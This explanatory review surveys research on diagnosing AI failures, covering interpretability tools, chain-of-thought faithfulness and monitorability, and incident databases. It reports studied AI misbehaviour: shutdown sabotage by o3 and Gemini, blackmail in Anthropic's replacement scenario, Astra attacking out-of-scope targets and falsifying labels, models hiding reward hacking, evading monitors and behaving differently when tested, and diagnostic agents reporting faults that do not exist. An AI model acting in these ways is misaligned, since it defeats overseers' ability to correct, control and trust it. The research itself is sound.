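When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

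*a* ≈ *c* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *a* is the list of activations, *c* is a constant, the *d*'s are the patterns and the *s*'s are their strengths. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce *a* accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. People or language models then label each pattern by reading the texts in which it is strongest. If a pattern is strong mainly in texts about deception, for example, an investigator might check whether it was also strong when an agent gave a false report.

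Such a label is a hypothesis. A pattern that is active during a failure may have caused it, or may just reflect the subject of the conversation. Researchers can test this by strengthening or suppressing the pattern and seeing whether the output changes.

An attribution graph traces how patterns of activity inside a model lead to one another. Researchers replace parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, run a prompt, and record which patterns strengthened which others on the way to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used that step.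 But they reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of what the model was doing.

Internal tools helped only modestly in *AuditBench*. On models trained on documents and with the weaker method against disclosure, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. Internal tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, was one of the better tools.

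This was probably a hard test for sparse autoencoders, because the researchers applied them to 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only in certain situations may leave no trace in the activations for such prompts. After an incident, investigators with the logs and the weights could examine the activations for the input that caused the failure, so these tools may well be more useful for diagnosis than the benchmark results suggest. Investigators can't do this if the operator has replaced the model without keeping a copy.

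### Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

When an agent fails, investigators often first want to know which step went wrong. A log may contain dozens of steps, and an early mistake can make many later ones look faulty. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive step in each log. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2%.

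These failures arose naturally, so the answers in the dataset are human judgements. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) used planted faults instead. Its system, developed at Amazon, looks for faults in the material around a model, such as its system prompt, tool descriptions and reference documents. It starts with a user's complaint and works out how the agent's answer differed from what the user expected. A language model then reads the log backwards to find the earliest step that introduced the difference. Finally, another agent opens the files that this model flagged and recommends a correction.

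The researchers tested the system on 60 artificial logs with up to 16 steps. It identified the faulty step in 72.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%), and the right step was among its top three in 85%. No whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 72.7% (43 would be 71.7% and 44 would be 73.3%), so the figure may be an average over several runs or come from a subset. The system recommended the right kind of correction to the right file in 82% of cases, more often than it found the faulty step, because the second agent often recovered from a mistake by the first.

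The reference documents an agent uses may be outdated, or they may lack the information it needs. Both faults look the same in the log, where the agent gives a wrong answer and the user corrects it. For these faults, the system chose the right repair 33% of the time when it relied on the first agent's analysis, and 83% when the second agent could read the documents. An operator who saves the conversation but not the version of the documents the agent used will often be unable to tell which fault occurred.

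The high scores may not carry over to real logs. Each artificial log had one planted cause, and the user's complaint pointed to the mistake. A simple prompt with no guidance separated all the dissatisfied users from the satisfied ones, which suggests that the complaints were unusually clear. The method also depends on the agent's written reasoning to show which sources it used, and that reasoning isn't always reliable.

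Diagnostic agents can report faults that don't exist. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, planted a fault in a demonstration application made of 24 connected services and asked AI agents to diagnose it. They also asked the agents about the same application when nothing was wrong, and some reported incidents anyway. Without extra help, Claude Code took an average of 348 seconds to examine the healthy application and 92 seconds to examine the faulty one. The study also found that a product made by the company behind it raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 100%. This figure needs independent confirmation. The false alarms are more credible because some remained even with the product, where the company had less reason to look for them.

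### Planted and natural faults

Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found a gap between the faults that existing tools can simulate and the failures that occur in real AI systems. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from tests with planted faults might not transfer to real situations.

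Planted faults also tend to be strong, because researchers need to be sure the fault is there. A model counted as faulty only if the hospital tag changed more than 85% of its predictions. A naturally occurring shortcut might affect only a few predictions, and only when the image is also unclear. The 2020 study of heat maps acknowledges that its categories may not cover faults that result from several factors together. Tests on such faults would also need a different way of scoring answers, since there may be no single cause to name.

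How researchers plant a fault also affects how easily tools can find it. In *AuditBench*, the most successful tool found 86.6% of the planted behaviours when models had learned them from documents and had the weaker training against disclosing them. When models had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training, the tool did only slightly better than ordinary chat. A natural fault may be easier to find than a planted one, because most faulty models have not been deliberately trained to hide their faults, or harder, because nobody has written 40,000 documents describing it.

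Failure on a planted fault is therefore more informative than success. A tool that misses a single, strong fault that nobody tried to hide will probably miss weaker ones, but one that finds it may still fail on a real incident. Better tests could use natural failures whose cause engineers later confirmed by changing one thing, such as gpt-oss-120b's lower scores on Azure, which were caused by outdated serving software. If the operator kept the original records, researchers could give them to a diagnostic tool without revealing the cause.

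## Experiments on stated reasoning and apparent motives

Investigators may be able to learn why an agent acted by reading its chain of thought, or written reasoning. If an agent deleted a customer's files, for example, it may have written "this folder looks like a duplicate, so I can remove it". That sentence explains the deletion only if the apparent duplication led to it. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it identifies the factors that produced the output. They test for this by deliberately introducing a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

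### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. They added biases to models' prompts, for example by suggesting that an expert favoured one of the answers. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) explains that they compared similar cases that differed in the biasing feature. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the biases systematically changed the answers but that the models' explanations did not mention them.

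In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed this into a test for models trained to reason at length. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different option from the one it had chosen. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the change. A second language model then checked whether the reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

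The team used six kinds of hint, and *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) gives the wording of each. In one, the user says which answer they think is right. In another, a black square marks the suggested option in ten worked examples. Others put the answer in the question's metadata or in what looks like grading code.

Some answers would have changed without the hint, so the team corrected for chance. Suppose each question has four options, and 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option while 10 switch to either of the other two. If random switches fall evenly on all three options, about 5 of the 30 were random and the hint caused the other 25. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 30 cases, the faithfulness rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

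Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so investigators shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is detailed. Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied with the type of hint. Models mentioned the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but they mentioned a hint that presented the suggested option as their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

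These rates depend heavily on the judge. For *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an automated research system built at Redwood Research ran the test on thirty models under human direction. DeepSeek-R1 appeared far more faithful than the Anthropic team had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to the original when the older Claude 3 Opus was used. In one case, R1 worked through the legal arguments in a question, arrived at option B, and added that the metadata also gave B, "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus judged that the answer depended on the hint, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it didn't. Both had R1's complete reasoning, which supports either conclusion.

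All thirty models had higher faithfulness rates for incorrect hints than for correct ones. This is encouraging for people who investigate incidents, because a harmful action is more likely to follow from a misleading input than from a helpful one. Young cites a study of logic puzzles with a similar pattern, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

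Investigators also need a model's reasoning, not just its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of them, but the answer shown to the user mentioned it in only 33%. The study found these mentions by searching for keywords, so some may not be admissions that the hint mattered, but the gap is still large. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually don't include a model's reasoning. For many of the newest models, developers give outsiders only a summary of it.

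### When a model needs its written reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not correspond neatly to a series of steps. A hint can also influence several close choices as the model reasons. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how the resulting reasoning looks plausible throughout, with no logical gap for a reader to find.

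Another problem is that the hints are very simple. A model can take in "the correct answer is A" without writing anything about it, whereas planning complicated sabotage would probably require written steps. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether reasoning is more revealing when a model needs it. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose whole-number answers a model is very unlikely to guess. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, then supplied one of 131 clues to the answer, some of which took several steps to work out. If the model then got the answer right, it must have used the clue.

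In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the reasoning may have omitted both the steps needed to work out the clue and any mention of the clue. It also asked another model to judge from the reasoning whether the first model had used a clue or had really solved the problem. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention.

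METR's main result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In its example, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model claims in its reasoning that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful because the reasoning includes every step of the calculation, even though the model's claim about the source is false. This definition is enough for detecting that a model used a clue, but an investigator who wants to know which email or web page misled an agent also needs the source to be right. Under the stricter definition, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complicated clues.

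The experiment was also somewhat artificial, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues until METR wrote an unnatural prompt that made it use them. The detector would be less impressive in routine monitoring. If 10 runs in 10,000 involved a clue, it would probably find all 10 but raise about 380 false alarms. False alarms matter less after an incident, when investigators already know which run to examine.

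### How monitorability has changed

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its tendency to do so. Both the need and the tendency can change from one model to the next. METR's strongest result depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning, but when a harmful action was simple, an investigator relies on the model's tendency to do so. In October 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that people could follow the reasoning of several leading models and that it contained most of what they needed to reach the same answers.

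OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability, which OpenAI measures by asking a second model, the monitor, what the first one did. In some tests, researchers change the first model's input, as in the hint experiment, and the monitor has to determine whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the first model took or determine whether it cheated. The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that always raises an alarm therefore scores zero. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

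When the monitor read only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, but it remained in two tests. In one of them, a set of health questions, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. (Astra's final answers, on the other hand, mentioned the change more often than Sol's.)

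Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the case for relying on METR's result, which came from 2025 models and applies only to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning. There will be fewer such tasks as models improve.

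Astra also has more control over its reasoning. When researchers told the models how to format their reasoning, such as by using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection in tests that instructed it to, but that there was no evidence it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. These tests mostly show what Astra can do when told to, but the drop in monitorability appeared without any such instruction. Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

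Losing this evidence would be serious for some incidents. If an agent does poor work on safety research, its actions may not show whether it was unable to do better or was deliberately underperforming, and its reasoning is one of the few records that might. Developers can also damage that record. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking could lead it to hide the behaviour, so responding to one incident with such a penalty could make the next one harder to diagnose. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this sort on Astra's reasoning, and is still investigating why the model's control increased.

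### Why models resisted shutdown

Even when a model's reasoning is available, people may disagree about the motive behind its behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. The models were working through mathematics problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the user had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

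One explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang classes several behaviours as self-preservation, including blackmail by models threatened with replacement. Another is that the shutdown would have stopped the models from finishing a task the user had given them, and they did not know which instruction took priority.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers. On the third request, it learned that the next request would shut it down before it could submit its answers. They ran each condition 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately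 requested the next problem.

| Condition | Expected if the model wants to survive | Expected if it wants to finish the task | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | Resistance | Resistance | 7% |
| The same, but the user says in advance to allow shutdown | Resistance | Some resistance | 84% |
| The user also says that shutdown takes priority over the task | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
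| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | More resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |

Both explanations predict resistance in the first condition, so logs from that condition could not show which is correct, however many were collected. The predictions differ when the user sets a clear priority or the task is finished. Gemini always complied in those conditions, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

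The model's reasoning was consistent with these results. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its task or save its progress. The changes in behaviour are better evidence, since a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what actually led to its actions.

Gemini complied in 7% of runs. In the other 93%, it most often tried to submit early, save its results or read the relevant files, which counted as non-compliance even though they aren't sabotage. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

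Palisade also tested clearer instructions in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025). The strongest version was that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the prompt it had written. One possible reason is that DeepMind's prompt included an instruction to keep requesting problems. The researchers had added this because Gemini sometimes stopped without making a request, believing this was how to accept the shutdown, which means that some apparent resistance was an attempt to comply.

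A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the models may well have treated staying on as useful for their goals, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. Another replied that resisting shutdown because it would block the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the results can be explained without such a tendency. The first commenter answered that task-driven resistance is worrying enough, because being switched off would interfere with almost any task. By then, they disagreed less about what had caused the behaviour than about what it implied for future models.

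Palisade later agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than an overall motivation to survive. Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. A thousand runs without resistance are compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 0.3%. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, BlueDot's account of a one-week replication, leaves open whether models given clear instructions would resist again under more pressure to finish the task.

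### The same method applied to other misbehaviour

*Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026) describes investigations of several other kinds of misbehaviour. In one, the investigators traced DeepSeek-R1's deception to an attempt to be consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which they had written into the conversation. Changing the prompt or the environment was by far their most effective way to check an explanation, but they warn that it can be hard to know what such a change alters. For example, the Google DeepMind prompt clarified both which instruction took priority and how to comply, so either clarification could have caused the rise from 84% to 100%.

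A test environment can also make a model appear to have a motive. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (March 2026) draws on more than 20 test environments and warns that conflicting instructions or accidental nudges can produce striking behaviour. Investigating that behaviour often reveals a flaw in the test and little about the model.

AISI used a similar comparison on Astra, in simulated cybersecurity challenges that were very hard to solve by legitimate means. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets there in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. As with the shutdowns, unclear instructions explain most of the behaviour. But in a set of runs that AISI had picked as especially likely to go out of bounds, Astra's reasoning always considered what was in scope, so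 it was aware that there might be a limit, and it often went ahead anyway.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. The explanation almost certainly changed the behaviour. But the new prompt also stressed that accuracy mattered, so the result doesn't establish that concern for welfare motivated the original falsifications.

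### Failures that do not recur in a test

All these experiments rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned that an executive planned to replace them, and where they could blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

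If those rates held in an investigation, an investigator would need four runs for a 95% chance of seeing the blackmail at least once if the model took the situation as real, and about 45 if it recognised the test. The difference in rates doesn't prove that recognising the test prevented the blackmail, because Anthropic did not assign the belief at random. Some detail of a particular run might have both made the scenario seem false and made blackmail less attractive.

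The reasoning of newer models often refers to being tested. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Apollo found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

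Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Among non-compliant runs in the shutdown experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of those without the advance instruction and 89% of those with it. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may try to solve it. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but does not yet know how much this affected Astra's attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their permitted scope.

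Investigators can make a test more realistic by starting from a real record. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had Astra write a new final turn while another model imitated the tools. A judge asked to pick the original from each pair of real and simulated versions chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios, though Sol's did so in only 2.8%. An operator that has kept the conversation and files from an incident could replay the moments before the failure in the same way. The awareness figures include only what a model writes down, so a model that writes less may recognise more tests than its figure shows.

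## What collections of incidents record about causes

A record of a real incident, unlike an experiment with a planted fault, contains only what people wrote down at the time or worked out later. Companies that run AI services keep their own records, written by engineers who can see the logs. Outsiders compile the public databases, mainly from news reports and legal documents.

In operators' records, most incidents have familiar causes such as broken chips and wrong settings, while the editors of public databases often can't establish a cause. Operators' greater access explains part of the difference, but the collections also cover different events. Operators usually define an incident as a disruption of the service, whether or not it harmed anyone, so many of the events in their records would not meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

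### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft services that give customers access to models such as GPT-4. It compares them with an equal number of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

Engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other services. Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). One reason is that the generative AI services were new, and 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Another is that a model can give a useless answer without producing an error that a monitor would detect. Engineers took about 70% longer on average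 to end a generative AI incident than one of the others (1.12 units of time against 0.65). Microsoft's policy prevented the team from publishing the actual times.

To study causes, the team selected a smaller set of incidents that were severe, were not false alarms and had a detailed root-cause analysis. Two researchers read each record and chose one main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
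| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty processors make a model produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers run too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | The service accepts a badly formatted file for fine-tuning |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | A customer's badly constructed queries overload the processors |
| Operating errors | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

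None of these categories covers a fault in what a model has learned. The researchers built the categories from the incidents, so they apparently found few such faults, if any. Yet in 14.5% of the incidents, the service ran without errors but the output was bad, or a content filter misjudged it. The sample included only incidents with detailed analysis, so it probably left out any in which engineers traced a bad answer as far as the model and could get no further.

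The two researchers' labels agreed closely. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two classifications agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree if each assigned its categories at random, but as often as it actually used them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for causes was 0.93, although the team labelled the incidents in several rounds and reported the best one. This shows that two people understood the engineers' accounts in the same way, but if the engineers had blamed the wrong part, both readers would have copied the mistake.

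The way an incident ended is often poor evidence of its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They went back to an earlier version in 15.2% of cases and improvised a remedy in 22.4%, sometimes without knowing the cause. Another 19.7% ended without intervention. A successful return to an earlier version suggests that something in the update was responsible, but doesn't show which change. Engineers learn even less about the cause when a service recovers by itself.

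### Every serious incident in three months

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) avoids one problem with this sample by including incidents that had no detailed analysis. It classifies all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs models for customers. Automatic systems detected 74% of these incidents before customers reported a problem.

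The inference engine, the software that loads a model and carries out requests, accounted for about 60% of the incidents. Infrastructure accounted for 20%, and day-to-day operations for 4%. The remaining 16% were errors in a model's configuration, mostly missing or incorrect headers (the technical information sent with a request).

Every incident got a label, but some labels explain little. About 40% of the engine failures were timeouts, which means only that a request took too long. Others were crashes or slow responses. An engineer would still have to find out whether the engine was slow because of a sudden rise in traffic, a memory fault, an unusually long prompt or something else.

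When several factors contributed to an incident, Ranganathan and colleagues recorded the one that came first in its summary. If a model update and a new system prompt together caused a failure, the recorded cause would be whichever one the engineer happened to mention first. In 48% of the incidents, the staff only monitored the service until it recovered, so they made no repair that could have shown whether the recorded cause was correct.

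### The same symptom with different causes

Even a broken chip can be hard to identify. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1,300 incidents from April 2023 to March 2024 on Microsoft's clusters of GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. GPU-related failures made up 52.47% of the incidents, and memory errors were the most common kind.

In one case, a customer's training job stopped with a message that a GPU had an invalid number, and processor use and network traffic fell at the same time. Restarting the machine cleared the error, but it returned when training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between the driver version in the customer's package and the one on the machine, although the symptoms looked like faulty hardware. A single cause can also produce many different complaints. In sets of ten incidents with the same cause, users' reports contained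 about five to eight clearly different descriptions, depending on the type of cause.

The team built a diagnostic tool, also called TSGuard, that proposes a cause, runs a check on the machine and moves to the next possibility if the check fails. It found the cause of 86.3% of the incidents in a test set. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had only the written descriptions, was right 62.0% of the time. The tool also had a library of past incidents, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

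TSGuard was much better with familiar faults. When the researchers removed a software mismatch like the one above from its list of known causes, its accuracy on those incidents fell from 42.5% to zero. The incidents it missed had also taken engineers longer to resolve, with a median of 122 hours compared with 52.5 hours for all incidents.

### Failures between components

A failure can also begin where two working components meet. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. They classified each by where it began:

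- retrieving information (25.3%)
- generating text (20.7%)
- using tools (19.3%)
- coordinating the steps of a task (18.7%)
- passing data between components (16.0%)

One company's system answered questions from a collection of documents. It retrieved documents whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were similar to the question's. A scheduled job rebuilt the documents' embeddings with a newer model, but the system kept using the old model for questions. The average similarity between a question and the documents retrieved for it fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

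The explanation is simple, and a record of which model produced each set of embeddings would have revealed it. Testing either embedding model alone would not have helped, because each worked correctly.

In 51% of the 150 incidents, the system continued to pass its health checks while its output got worse. On average, it took 4.2 days to detect these failures and 12 minutes to detect a crash. In that time, the operator may have updated other parts of the system or deleted some of the logs.

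### Ordinary causes and missing cases

These studies are good evidence that many failures of AI services have ordinary causes that engineers can trace with the right records. Paul and Nandy cite similar evidence from outside the operators. In an analysis of 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, 45.7% came from the surrounding software and hardware, not from defects in the model.

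The percentages in each study depend heavily on how the researchers chose their incidents.

| Study | How the researchers chose incidents | Largest category of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis | Infrastructure, 27.2% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | All severe incidents in three months | Inference engine, about 60% |
| Yang and colleagues | Records containing terms such as "GPU" | GPU-related failures, 52.47% |
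| Paul and Nandy | Incidents with a documented root cause, leaving out most cloud outages | Retrieval, 25.3% |

Yang and colleagues searched for records that mention GPUs, so it isn't surprising that they found many GPU failures, and they acknowledge that the search may have exaggerated the share. A study that left out most cloud outages could not have found that they were common. The first three samples also all come from Microsoft.

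Requiring a documented cause creates a more serious problem. Suppose an operator has 1,000 serious incidents, and its engineers trace 600 of them to ordinary causes and can't explain the rest. Researchers who studied only the explained incidents would conclude that every incident had an ordinary cause. They would conclude the same if the engineers had explained only 60. To tell these situations apart, readers need to know how many incidents were left out for lack of a known cause. Neither of the two studies with this requirement gives that number.

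The missing cases probably differ from the documented ones. A wrong file path or an expired password leaves a clear trace in the logs, but a shortcut learned in training, or a trait passed from one model to another through lists of numbers, leaves almost none. Sampling only documented causes therefore favours failures that are easiest to document.

### Labelling causes from outside

In October 2025 the AI Incident Database listed about 1,200 incidents, from car crashes to discrimination, supported by 5,300 reports. Its editors seldom have access to the systems involved.

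In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed what is now called the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, a way to infer technical causes from such reports. An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, together with expert knowledge, to infer how the system probably worked. Finally, the annotator compares incidents with similar goals and methods to infer what may have gone wrong, such as drift or biased training data.

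Each label comes with the passages that support it and the annotator's reasons. The annotator marks the label "known" if nearly certain of it, or "potential" if it is only likely. Readers can therefore separate what the reports establish from what an expert has guessed, and later annotators can upgrade or reject a guess.

In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% potential. These figures include labels for goals, which are easier to identify than methods or causes. Pittaras and McGregor's averages imply 49 labels for goals, 100 for methods and 155 for causes, and 148 of these labels were known. If all the goals were known, only 99 of the other 255 labels were, or 39%. The share for causes alone was probably lower, because reports more often reveal a system's method than the reason it failed.

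The labels are also not independent, because annotators use earlier incidents as a guide. If annotators attribute the first few translation failures to biased data, they are more likely to suggest biased data for the next one. Biased data may then look like a common cause when labels are counted, even though the count rests on a few early judgements. Counting only the known labels would reduce this problem but leave a much smaller sample.

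Other taxonomies use "cause" in a broader sense. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it took place before or after deployment. These categories help sort a large collection, but they don't explain how a failure happened.

### What the editors can't find out

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. An unavailable fact exists, but the editors can't get it. For example, a company may know which version of a model it was running but not disclose it. An unattainable fact can't be recovered by anyone, perhaps because the operator never kept the logs or someone destroyed them. They conclude that a database would still have gaps even if the law required companies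 to report everything they knew.

They consider the link between an AI system and a harm similarly uncertain. Saying that the system caused the harm means that the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Tests that make controlled changes can often provide good evidence about this, but the editors of a public database can't run them.

Many entries are also hard to tell apart. Two cars of the same model may crash, one because it braked without reason and the other because it misread a sign. If the reports contain no technical details, the editors can't know whether the same fault caused both crashes. Conversely, a single entry may cover several faults. When an incident lasts for years, the operator may have replaced the AI model several times, and each version may have failed for a different reason.

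Other entries have no technical fault to label because the software worked as intended, for instance when a fraudster used it to make a convincing fake video. Partly for such reasons, only 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had labels from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy when Paeth and colleagues wrote.

### Comparing a database with driving records

For most kinds of AI system, nobody has a complete record of incidents to compare with a public database. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on the state's roads must report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and report each year how far the cars have driven.

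*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test what the database can reveal. Health agencies often have incomplete counts of an infection, so they describe an outbreak by phases. The researchers defined six phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They applied the same rules to incidents in the database and to collisions in the state's records, and checked whether the two gave the same phase for each month.

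They agreed in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Kappa was therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

which is almost no agreement beyond chance. (The study gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025. That is 74 months, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong.) Allowing for delays in news coverage did not help much. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and the highest value at any delay of up to six months was 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

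Missing reports explain much of the result. California recorded at least one collision every month, but the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, so the two could not agree in those. In the other 39 months, they agreed a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance, so the database was still a poor guide even when it contained incidents.

The two sources also covered different events. The database included cars outside California and Teslas whose drivers were supposed to supervise them, while the state's records covered only driverless cars being tested there, so some of the disagreement would remain even if journalists reported every crash. A fairer comparison would have limited the database to the same cars and places.

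Abraham and colleagues then read the individual reports, leaving out those involving Teslas. They identified the arrival of Waymo's cars in California and the expansion and later withdrawal of its competitor Cruise. Two of these three events matched changes in the official records. They argue that statistics from a database should support experts' judgement, not replace it. This is reasonable, but they did the reading themselves and do not report a test with experts who had not seen the official records.

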